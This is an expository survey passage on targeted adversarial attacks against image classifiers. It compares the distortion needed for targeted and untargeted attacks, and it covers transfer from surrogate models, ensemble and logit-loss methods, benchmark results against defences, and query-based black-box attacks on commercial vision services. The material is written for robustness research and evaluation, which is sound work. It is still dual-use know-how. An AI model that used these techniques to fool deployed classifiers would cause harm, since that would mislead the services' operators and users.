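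Some published success rates are still based on unrounded images, which ordinary image files cannot store. Wang and colleagues found this in several studies and recommend saving each image as PNG or JPG before testing it. PNG preserves the rounded values exactly, but JPG compression changes them again and may remove more of the perturbation than rounding did.

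## How much more a chosen class costs than any wrong class

An untargeted attacker can stop at the nearest edge of the region that the classifier assigns to the true class. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular region, which may lie farther away. If $y$ is the true class and $d_t$ is the length of the smallest change that puts the image into class $t$, the smallest change that causes any error has length

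$$d_{\text{any}} = \min_{t\neq y} d_t$$

so a chosen class never costs less than the cheapest wrong class. In the three-class example of the previous section, class B cost a budget of 0.05 and class C cost 0.2.

How far an attacker must change an image to reach a target class depends on the margin to close and on how fast that margin closes as the image changes. A class that starts at a margin of −2 and gains 4 per unit of distance is 0.5 away. A class that starts at −1 and gains only 1 per unit is 1 away, even though it had the higher score on the original image. These estimates assume that the logits change linearly along the path. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version (a correlation above 0.9) on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10.

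Other classes can lie between an image and the attacker's chosen class. Suppose class A covers a line up to 1, B covers the stretch from 1 to 2, and C begins at 2. An image at 0.9 is 0.1 away from B but 1.1 away from C, and has to cross all of B to reach C. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such non-adjacent regions when discussing a defence that attacks a suspicious image a second time to try to push it back into its true class. If the image is just inside C, the shortest way out leads to B, so the defence removes the attacker's class without restoring the right one.

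### Distances to the cheapest, a random and the hardest target

Carlini and Wagner made the first systematic measurement. The table gives the average distance their attacks needed. The last two columns show distances divided by the distance for the target that needed the least.

| Norm and dataset | Cheapest | Random | Hardest | Random ÷ cheapest | Hardest ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
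| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| L2, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| L0, MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| L0, ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 | 108 |

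The extra distortion needed to reach a chosen class, rather than any wrong class, is smallest in L-infinity and largest in L0, where the hardest ImageNet targets required changing about 6 per cent of all pixels. It is also larger on ImageNet than on MNIST, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and therefore more that are very easy or very hard to reach. The hardest case on MNIST was turning a 7 into a 6, one of the few L2 attacks that visibly changed the image.

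Two of the baselines are uncertain. The easiest-target averages for CIFAR-10 include zeros for the 20 per cent of images that the network already misclassified. Without those zeros, the average L2 distortion would be about 0.21, and a random target would require roughly 1.6 times as much distortion as the easiest one, instead of 1.9 times. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner left out misclassified images, but their text describes the outer columns of the table as the easiest and hardest of 100 sampled targets, while the table labels them "untargeted" and "least likely".

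A weaker attack also exaggerates how much more distortion a chosen class needs than any wrong class. On ImageNet, the iterated gradient sign attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack both needed an L-infinity distortion of 0.004 to cause any error. For a random target class, the iterated gradient sign attack needed 0.01 and Carlini and Wagner's needed 0.006. For the hardest target class, they needed 0.03 and 0.01 respectively.

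Even the hardest ImageNet targets require an L-infinity perturbation of only 0.01, about a third of a typical budget of 8/255. An experiment at that budget on an undefended network will therefore reach nearly every target, and its success rate won't measure how much extra perturbation a chosen class requires compared with any wrong class.

### The same pictures at four sizes

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how the extra difficulty of forcing a chosen class, rather than any wrong class, changes with the number of input values. They took three collections of large images and shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the input grew from 12,288 to 480,000 values. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of input size, because their pictures and classes differ too. Of the three collections, VegSeed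 shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 shows 30 dishes, and ResynthDB holds pictures from ten AI image generators, which the classifier has to identify.

At each size they attacked the classifier that had best resisted untargeted attacks, in most cases an adversarially trained one. The attack followed the gradient and stopped as soon as it succeeded. They then recorded the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per input value, that sufficed for 90 per cent of the images. Dividing the targeted figure by the untargeted one gives these ratios, first averaged over all target classes and then for the hardest class:

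| MSE ratio, average / hardest target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 / 6.25 | 3.32 / 4.50 | 2.17 / 2.97 | 2.25 / 3.15 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 / 5.46 | 3.17 / 5.00 | 2.92 / 4.15 | 2.63 / 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 / 6.46 | 2.27 / 3.41 | 2.52 / 3.71 | 3.90 / 6.48 |

MSE squares the change, so the ratio of amplitudes is the square root of these numbers. An average target needs a perturbation 1.5 to 2.0 times as strong as an untargeted one, and the hardest target needs one 1.7 to 2.5 times as strong. On VegSeed at 64 pixels, a typical pixel value moved by 6.6 brightness steps to cause any error and by 12.9 to reach an average target. At 400 pixels, the figures were 1.7 and 2.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined every pair of true class and target class, and found none that was impossible to attack in practice.

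Their further claim, that the extra distortion needed for a targeted attack shrinks as images grow, holds better for differences than for ratios. The difference between targeted and untargeted MSE falls with almost every increase in size, but so does the untargeted MSE. The ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE rises between 256 and 400 pixels in five of the six series, and on ResynthDB it ends slightly above where it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise in very small perturbations. Changes of classifier may also contribute. The Food-30 tests used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every size, and their average ratio falls steadily, whereas the ResynthDB tests used three architectures.

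The ratios may also be somewhat too high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the attack's step size for the untargeted runs but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted ones, so the targeted runs may have changed the images more than necessary.

### A theorem about very large images

The same paper contains a proof that the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen class, rather than any wrong class, becomes "asymptotically negligible" as the number of input values $n$ goes to infinity. The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills at least half the volume of an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the points more than ε from that set in L2 distance make up at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the volume. At a distance of 1.5, that is less than 0.1 per cent for any $n$.

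For an untargeted attack this works directly, since the wrong classes together normally fill more than half of the cube. A single target class doesn't. The proof therefore assumes that every class region fills at least some share $V_0$ of the cube, and first enlarges the target region by a distance $\varepsilon_0$ until it covers half. A distance of $\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ is enough. The ordinary argument then adds ε on top. If γ is the untargeted MSE, so that $\varepsilon^2 = n\gamma$, the targeted MSE is

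$$\frac{(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_0)^2}{n} = \gamma\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^2$$

With γ fixed and $n$ growing, the bracket tends to 1.

The factor is still far from 1 at realistic sizes. For 1,000 classes with equal regions, a 224 by 224 pixel image with 150,528 values, and an MSE of 0.00001, the untargeted length ε is 1.23 and the extra length $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.48. The factor is the square of (1.23 + 1.48)/1.23, or about 4.9. The paper's final bound has an additional 2 in front of the square root, which makes it looser and gives 11.7.

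The limit also depends on γ staying fixed as $n$ grows, but γ fell in the experiments. The formula depends on the product $n\gamma$, which is the squared L2 length of the untargeted change. On Food-30, that length grew from about 2.0 for the smallest images to 5.2 for the largest, and the average ratio fell. On ResynthDB, the length stayed between 0.9 and 1.4, and the ratio showed no lasting decline. We would expect this pattern if targeting a chosen class added a roughly constant length to the change, though twelve data points are weak evidence.

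The premise about volumes is harder to defend than it looks, because nearly all of the cube is static noise, and accuracy on photographs does not constrain how a classifier divides up noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair portion of the cube, since the average portion is one divided by the number of classes. But if the smallest region filled only $10^{-100}$ of the volume, which is not implausible in 150,528 dimensions, the factor in the example would be about 64.

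The other premise is that the images of a class are not concentrated in a small part of the cube. The probability that the targeted attack exists is at least $1 - U_i e^{-\pi n\gamma}$, where $U_i$ is the highest density of class $i$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this premise by fitting a box around tens of thousands of augmented images per class and computing its volume. The volume shrank at least exponentially with $n$, as $e^{-\lambda n}$, with λ averaging 0.80 for VegSeed at 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96. The highest density must then be at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the bound is positive only if γ exceeds λ/π. Even for the lower λ, this requires an MSE of about 0.25, or a change of half the brightness range in a typical pixel. The researchers acknowledge that theory is inconclusive for real images.

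Even if both premises hold, the theorem compares guaranteed distances, not actual ones. The nearest error may be much closer than its guaranteed distance, so reaching the target class may take a change many times larger than reaching that error, without contradicting the proof. The measured ratios are therefore a better guide than the formula. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, with 15 equal regions, they were 2.25 and 3.15, while the formula gives 1.45.

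### Weaker at a fixed budget, stronger in what it achieves

Some papers appear to disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, while Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, concludes that targeted attacks are "much weaker".

Much of the dispute is about terminology. Suppose the three wrong classes lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from an image. With a budget of 1.5, an untargeted attack succeeds, but an attack on a randomly drawn target succeeds one time in three. With a budget of 3, both always succeed, and the targeted attacker also chooses the wrong class. Targeting is the greater capability, but it succeeds less often on a small budget because it must reach a particular class.

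Lindqvist's PGD results fit this account. With a budget of 8/255, the untargeted attack reduced a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.3 per cent on clean images to 10.9 per cent, while the attack with random targets reduced it to 44.9 per cent.

Lindqvist's results for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack do not fit this pattern. The untargeted version left 8.5 per cent accuracy, while the targeted version left 84.0 per cent, or 85.7 per cent with the confidence parameter κ at 40. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so a budget that is too small cannot explain the difference. Carlini and Wagner reached the random target on every CIFAR-10 image they tried, which would leave an accuracy of zero. An error in Lindqvist's set-up is a more plausible explanation than a general weakness of targeted attacks.

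Lindqvist also cites Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, as finding targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones. According to Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, the organisers set perturbation limits between 4 and 16 brightness steps and ran every attacked image through every submitted defence. Sharma and Le's *CAAD 2018* (2018) likewise describes the contest as a test of transfer to unknown defences. The contest's scores therefore combine the extra difficulty of reaching a chosen class with the difficulty of transfer, and do not show how much an attacker who has the weights must change an image to reach that class.

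### Attacking every class in turn

A tester who attacks each wrong class separately can find errors that a single untargeted attack misses. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack called MultiTargeted that does this. It restarts PGD for each wrong class $t$, increases $z_t - z_y$, and counts any misclassification as a success. Because this loss ignores third classes, a true targeted attack that uses it can fail when a third class scores highest, but MultiTargeted counts that result as a success.

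They explain the advantage with an image that has a single input value and three possible classes. To illustrate this with added numbers, suppose the attacker may shift the value by δ between −1 and 1. The margin of B over the true class A is δ − 1.1, and the margin of C over A is −1.2δ − 1.1. B can never win, since its highest margin is −0.1, at δ = 1. C wins at δ = −1 with a margin of 0.1. An ordinary untargeted attack increases the margin of whichever wrong class is currently ahead. If it starts at a positive δ, that class is B, so it moves to δ = 1 and fails. With two random starts it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, while MultiTargeted tries C explicitly and always succeeds.

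For linear classifiers this is a general result. Each logit difference is linear, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. The margin loss is the largest of these differences and can have a separate peak for each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best attack with one restart per wrong class if the network is linear within the budget and the set of allowed changes is convex. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.16 per cent of the existing errors. It found all of them when both wrong classes were reachable and 92.39 per cent when only one was. Ordinary untargeted testing is therefore least reliable when few wrong classes are reachable, as should be the case with a good defence.

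On deep networks, MultiTargeted's gains over ordinary PGD are modest. With equal computation at 8/255, PGD reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.51 per cent, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05 per cent. On an MNIST network, PGD was slightly stronger, leaving accuracy at 88.21 per cent compared with 88.43 per cent for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear around its test images, so extra random starts helped more than extra targets.

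A small gain can still change a comparison between defences. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks, one with additional denoising layers. The denoising network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted. The team targeted only the highest-scoring wrong classes because trying all 999 would take a lot of computation, and two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD.

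AutoAttack, now a standard test of robustness, relies heavily on the same approach. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first is untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The second, often called APGD-T, runs Auto-PGD against nine target classes in turn, using a rescaled logit difference as its loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change and also tries nine targets. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model. Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1 per cent of those in ImageNet.

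It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the targets themselves, because varying the loss helps even without a target class. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between cross-entropy and a margin-type loss during one run lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.05 to 1.39 percentage points on average.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to divide a limited number of queries among untargeted runs, random restarts and runs targeting the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The algorithm added whichever run most improved the result per query on 17 robust networks. With 4,000 queries, it chose no targeted runs. With 12,000, it gave targeted runs 43 per cent of the queries in L0 and 39 per cent in L2, but under 1 per cent in L-infinity and none in L1. The resulting L-infinity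 test still matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks that were not used to select the runs, so random restarts can achieve much of what targeted runs do in that norm.

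## Targeted attacks without access to the model

All the attacks described so far need gradients from the attacked model. An attacker who cannot get them can build the image on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, or query the attacked model and use its outputs to infer a useful direction in which to change the image. Transfer needs no queries, but the attacked model often does not classify the image as the target class. Query-based attacks can produce the target class, though they may take thousands of queries per image.

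### Why the target class rarely transfers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared targeted and untargeted transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and hand-picked a target class for each that was far in meaning from the true class. The network used to build a targeted image always classified it as the target, but the other networks did so in only 0 to 4 per cent of cases. Untargeted images of similar strength transferred well, and the other networks classified only 5 to 39 per cent of them correctly.

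Suppose a surrogate and another model both stop outputting "cat" once an image has moved a certain distance in some direction. Beyond that point, the surrogate outputs "ostrich" and the other model outputs "dog". An untargeted attack in that direction works on both, but an attack aimed at "ostrich" works only on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they mapped the predictions of all five networks on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. The borders of the true class nearly coincided across networks, but farther out the networks assigned different classes to the same points. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 classes on the plane.

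The same pattern appeared on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. It gave labels unrelated to the true object for 57 per cent of the targeted images built on VGG-16, but labels close to the target for only 2 per cent. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged these matches by eye.

Some images are much better starting points than others. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how likely each starting point was to yield an example that transfers. The average probability for targeted attacks was 0.02, and no starting point exceeded 0.6.

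Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, express the need for agreement between models as a formula. They posit an ideal classifier that scores an image by what it really shows. Let γ be the ideal classifier's probability for the target minus its probability for the strongest other class, and let κ be an upper limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the ideal classifier and the models the image may meet. If γ is positive, the share $T$ of those models that output the target satisfies

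$$T \ge 1 - \frac{2\kappa}{\gamma^2}$$

The bound holds because a model that outputs some other class must have probabilities that differ from the ideal ones by at least γ in total. By Pinsker's inequality, its divergence is then at least γ²/2. If the average divergence is at most κ, no more than a fraction 2κ/γ² of the models can diverge that much. With κ at 0.05, a margin of 0.8 guarantees transfer to 84 per cent of models and a margin of 0.4 to 37.5 per cent, while a margin below 0.32 gives no guarantee.

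Jiang and colleagues generate new images with a second object in the background and no perturbation budget, so the ideal margin can be positive. A photograph of a cat with a change of 16/255 still shows a cat, so its ideal margin for "ostrich" is negative and the bound does not apply.

Resemblance to the target still seems to matter for small perturbations. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran targeted attacks from random noise with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and obtained patterns with recognisable features of the target class. They also computed one pattern per class, starting from a plain grey image and limiting changes to 16/255, and added each pattern to 1,000 photographs. VGG-16, the network used to compute the patterns, assigned the intended class to 65.9 per cent of the photographs on average. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on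 features of the target class that many models learn, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed without them.

### Ensembles of surrogates

An image optimised on one network also exploits that network's peculiarities. Liu and colleagues reduced this dependence by attacking several networks at once. With $p_t^{(i)}$ as the target probability on network $i$ and weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, their attack solves

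$$\min_{x'}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_t^{(i)}(x')\Big) + \lambda\,d(x,x')$$

When images were built on four of the five networks and tested on the fifth, the targeted success rate rose to between 38 and 46 per cent on the ResNets, 24 per cent on VGG-16 and 11 per cent on GoogLeNet. On Clarifai, it rose from 2 to 18 per cent. However, the changes to the images were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 brightness steps, compared with 23 for images built on a single network. Most later experiments use an L-infinity budget of 16/255, which limits the change in any pixel value to 16 steps, so the root-mean-square size cannot exceed 16.

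Averaging the probabilities means the loss can be low even when one network isn't fooled. If three of four equally weighted networks are certain of the target, the loss is only 0.29, even if the fourth gives the target no probability. Liu and colleagues noticed that some of their images missed the target on networks in the ensemble. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the plain ensemble attack reached the target for about 99 per cent or more of images on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, but for only 40.4 per cent on VGG-16, the fourth surrogate.

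### More steps and a plain logit loss

Until 2020, researchers typically ran transfer attacks for 20 iterations or fewer. That is enough for untargeted attacks, but Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer keeps improving with many more iterations. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative target logit, $-z_t$. The table gives the targeted success rates after 20 and 300 iterations for images generated on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

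| Tested on (target success, %) | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Target logit, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Target logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 9.4 |

The two losses look similar after 20 steps, so most of the difference did not appear in the short runs of earlier papers. The 300 steps took about three seconds per image.

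Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the fading gradient of cross-entropy, whereas the gradient of the logit loss with respect to the target logit is always −1. This cannot be the whole explanation. Their attack uses momentum, which divides each gradient by its size, and then takes only the sign. A uniformly smaller gradient would produce the same step. The direction differs too. The cross-entropy gradient from the second section can be written as

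$$\nabla_x L_t = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i\neq t} q_i\,\nabla_x z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}$$

The factor in front shrinks, but the bracket still contains the surrogate's other classes, weighted by their remaining probability. Part of each step therefore lowers the scores of classes that compete with the target on the surrogate, and another model may have different competitors. The logit loss omits these other classes. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also subtracts a competing class's logit, and Zhao and colleagues found that it consistently transferred worse than the logit loss, even though its gradient does not shrink as the attack approaches the target.

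The choice of surrogate can matter more than the loss. With the logit loss and 300 steps, attack images built on VGG-16 were classified as the target by another network at most 13.2 per cent of the time, and those built on Inception v3 at most 5.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skip connections, which carry signals past intermediate layers, make ResNet and DenseNet better surrogates.

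The choice of target can change which loss performs better. When the target was the class ranked second on the original image, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9 per cent of images and the logit loss on 83.8 per cent. When the target was the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1 per cent and the logit loss on 52.8 per cent. Testing only easy targets would therefore have missed the logit loss's advantage on hard ones.

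Zhao and colleagues also sent Google Cloud Vision 100 images built on four surrogates. The logit attack's success rate was 18 per cent for targeted attacks and 51 per cent for untargeted ones. A targeted attack counted as successful if the target or a similar class appeared anywhere in the service's list of up to ten labels, while an untargeted attack had to remove the true class from the list. The real gap between the two goals is therefore probably wider than the difference between these rates.

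### Changing the image or its features during the attack

A perturbation may work only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters, and random input transformations reduce this dependence. In the diverse-input method, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image at some of the steps before computing the gradient, so only changes that help at many sizes and positions accumulate. Zhao and colleagues compared this method with momentum and with smoothing the gradient by a fixed filter, and found that only the diverse-input method produced substantial targeted transfer by itself.

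Later methods vary the image more. Learn to Transform (L2T) chooses a new combination of transformations at each step. The self-universality attack optimises the whole image together with a random crop and rewards similar internal features in both. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports an average gain of 6 per cent over ODI, a method that projects the image onto random 3D objects. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, however, ODI did better, with an average success rate of 21.9 per cent against 10.8 per cent for self-universality. Rankings of these methods evidently depend on the loss and other techniques that researchers use with them.

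Clean feature mixup (CFM) applies the same idea inside the network. At random moments, the attacker blends the image's intermediate features with those of unrelated clean images. The perturbation must still push the network toward the target class despite this interference, so it is less likely to depend on one fragile combination of features.

An attacker can also improve a finished image by fine-tuning it in feature space, strengthening the features of the target class in a middle layer and weakening those of the original class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) proposes averaging along this fine-tuning path. For a cross-entropy attack from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, fine-tuning with averaging raised target success from 11.3 to 50.3 per cent, though the gains were smaller for stronger starting attacks. The paper's results without fine-tuning closely match those of Zhao and colleagues,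 who measured 10.9 per cent for the same pair of networks.

### Trained generators

All these methods search for a new perturbation for every image. A generator is a network that learns from many images how to produce perturbations, so it can pick up features typical of the target class. This moves much of the computation from the attack to the training. Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP) needs additional data and a separate generator for each target class.

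Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with their logit attack on ten target classes. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16/255, TTP did slightly better, with a success rate of 79.6 per cent on DenseNet-121 against 75.9 per cent for the logit attack. With four ResNets as surrogates and a budget of 8/255, the logit attack reached 92.6 per cent and TTP 63.2 per cent. They suspect that TTP relies on drawing patterns of the target class, which is hard to do within a small budget.

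A generator can also overfit to the network that guides its training. Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy (M3D) trains the generator against two classifiers and reduces the difference between their outputs, so that the attack's success depends less on the quirks of either classifier.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues also tested the targeted images they had built using ResNet-50 on seven other undefended networks and five defences. They used the settings given earlier (a budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations). The four methods below represent the approaches just described.

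| Tested on (target success, %) | Logit | CFM | M3D | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 57.2 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| *Convolutional networks* | | | | |
| VGG-16 | 22.8 | 54.2 | 89.2 | 80.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 16.7 | 62.9 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| Inception v3 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 59.0 | 79.4 |
| *Transformers* | | | | |
| ViT | 2.4 | 21.6 | 32.5 | 41.5 |
| PiT | 5.5 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 75.3 |
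| Visformer | 24.7 | 63.7 | 76.4 | 93.6 |
| Swin | 10.5 | 46.0 | 60.5 | 84.3 |
| *Defences* | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| HGD | 32.6 | 54.2 | 80.2 | 86.8 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NRP | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| DiffPure | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The published averages include the surrogate and the defences. On the seven other undefended networks, the logit attack averages 14.6 per cent, CFM 47.6, M3D 61.9 and L2T 77.6. An attacker with one public ResNet-50 can thus usually impose a chosen class on another undefended network, whereas ten years earlier Liu and colleagues measured at most 4 per cent from a single surrogate. ViT, which lacks the surrogate's convolutional layers, remains the hardest of the seven to attack.

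L2T's lead is surprising because its developers designed it for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues write that Everywhere Attack, a targeted method, is the best of the input transformations, but L2T does better on all seven networks in their results.

The logit attack is probably stronger than its benchmark score suggests. Zhao and colleagues reached 62.7 per cent from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 with the same budget and number of steps, against 22.8 in the benchmark. On Inception v3, however, the benchmark figure is higher, at 19.4 per cent against Zhao and colleagues' 9.4. The two teams used different image sizes and may have used different trained weights. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against directly comparing methods from different categories, since the methods can be combined and differ greatly in how much computation they need.

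### Behind the five defences

The HGD denoiser barely stops targeted transfer. L2T succeeds against it more often than against five of the seven undefended networks, and the logit attack succeeds against it more often than against any of the seven. Target success is much lower against the other defences. It is at most 0.4 per cent for the adversarially trained network and for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It is at most 3.5 per cent for NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, and for DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model.

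A purifier that removes nearly every chosen class can still leave many errors, so these low rates do not show that the defences restore the true class. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, L2T caused errors on 80.2 per cent of images behind NRP and 42.1 per cent behind DiffPure. The untargeted images differ from the targeted ones, so these figures do not measure how often the defences recover the true class after a targeted attack. On the adversarially trained network, the untargeted error rate stayed at about 40 per cent across the weak attacks, so most of those errors were probably ordinary mistakes.

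The success rates reported for the OPS attack against the defences appear to include any wrong class, not only the target, so they should not serve as evidence that targeted attacks get past these defences. The rates are 45.2 per cent on the adversarially trained network and 48.8 per cent behind NRP, but only 19.7 per cent on undefended VGG-16. No other targeted method exceeds 0.3 per cent on the adversarially trained network. SVRE, an ensemble attack, has an unexplained 18.1 per cent success rate behind NRP, twice its rate on ResNet-50, one of its surrogates.

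All of these are unaware attacks. The attacker optimised the images against an undefended ResNet-50, with no denoiser, noise or purifier.

### Robust models as surrogates

The choice of an ordinary ResNet-50 may also make the adversarially trained network look better than it is. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) took 36 architectures with ready-made weights from normal training and also trained each one adversarially. They built images for untargeted attacks on four small architectures, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on eight larger ones. The table gives average accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

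| Accuracy under untargeted attack, % | Adversarially trained victim | Normally trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Normally trained surrogate | 48.1 | 32.9 |

The robust surrogates were better against both types of victim, by a modest margin for normally trained victims and a very large one for adversarially trained victims. Comparing the columns with each other is harder because adversarially trained networks often make more mistakes on clean images.

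These results are for untargeted attacks, but there is reason to expect a similar effect in targeted ones. Surrogates trained to resist only small perturbations improve targeted transfer to other convolutional networks and to transformers. Awad and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks base their predictions on more meaningful parts of the image, and Zhao and colleagues had linked targeted transfer to such features. An attacker who picks a robust surrogate might therefore do considerably better than the benchmark's 0.2 per cent, which applies to ordinary surrogates.

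A surrogate can also become more useful without adversarial training. SASD-WS retrains the surrogate so that its loss changes less abruptly. In the benchmark, it reached 82.2 per cent on VGG-16 and 76.3 per cent behind HGD, but again only 0.2 per cent on the adversarially trained network. The section on label smoothing covers surrogates trained on softened labels.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

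An attacker who can see the model's scores does not need a surrogate. The simplest method is to raise and lower each pixel value slightly and record how the target's score changes. Estimating one gradient this way takes 536,406 queries for a 299-by-299 colour image.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used natural evolution strategies (NES) instead, which change all pixels at once in random directions. If $f$ is the target's score and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are random directions, the estimate is

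$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

For example, if an image has two pixels and the score's true slopes with respect to them are 3 and 1, the score rises by 4 per unit along the direction (1, 1) and by 2 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (4 + 2, 4 − 2)/2 = (3, 1), the true gradient.

The gradient estimate is rough because there are many more pixels than queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), a later paper on the method, used 50 queries per estimate and a σ of 0.001 against Inception v3. Those queries form 25 pairs, which cover only 25 directions out of 268,203, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. It still points slightly uphill on average, and the small gains add up over many steps. Ilyas and colleagues report that the method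 needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

At 50 queries per step, a 300-step attack takes 15,000 queries. By comparison, the untargeted score-based attack in AutoAttack is limited to 5,000. Targeted attacks generally need more steps than untargeted ones. An operator can make the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate by adding noise to each query, as the section on random preprocessing explains.

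Commercial services often return only the few highest-scoring labels. An untargeted attacker can still track the true class's score, but a targeted attacker cannot see the target class's score if it is not on the list. The attacker can instead start from a picture of the target class, which is already on the list, and move it towards the original image in small steps. Whenever the target's score falls too far, the attacker uses NES to raise it again. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision in this partial-information setting and describe their attack as the first targeted attack on a commercial machine learning system.

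### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

If the operator hides the scores, the attacker can still learn which side of the target's boundary an image is on. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduces qFool, a method for this setting. The untargeted version starts by adding random noise to the original image until the label changes. Random noise rarely produces a chosen class, and in the 2016 transfer tests it never did so on any of the five networks.

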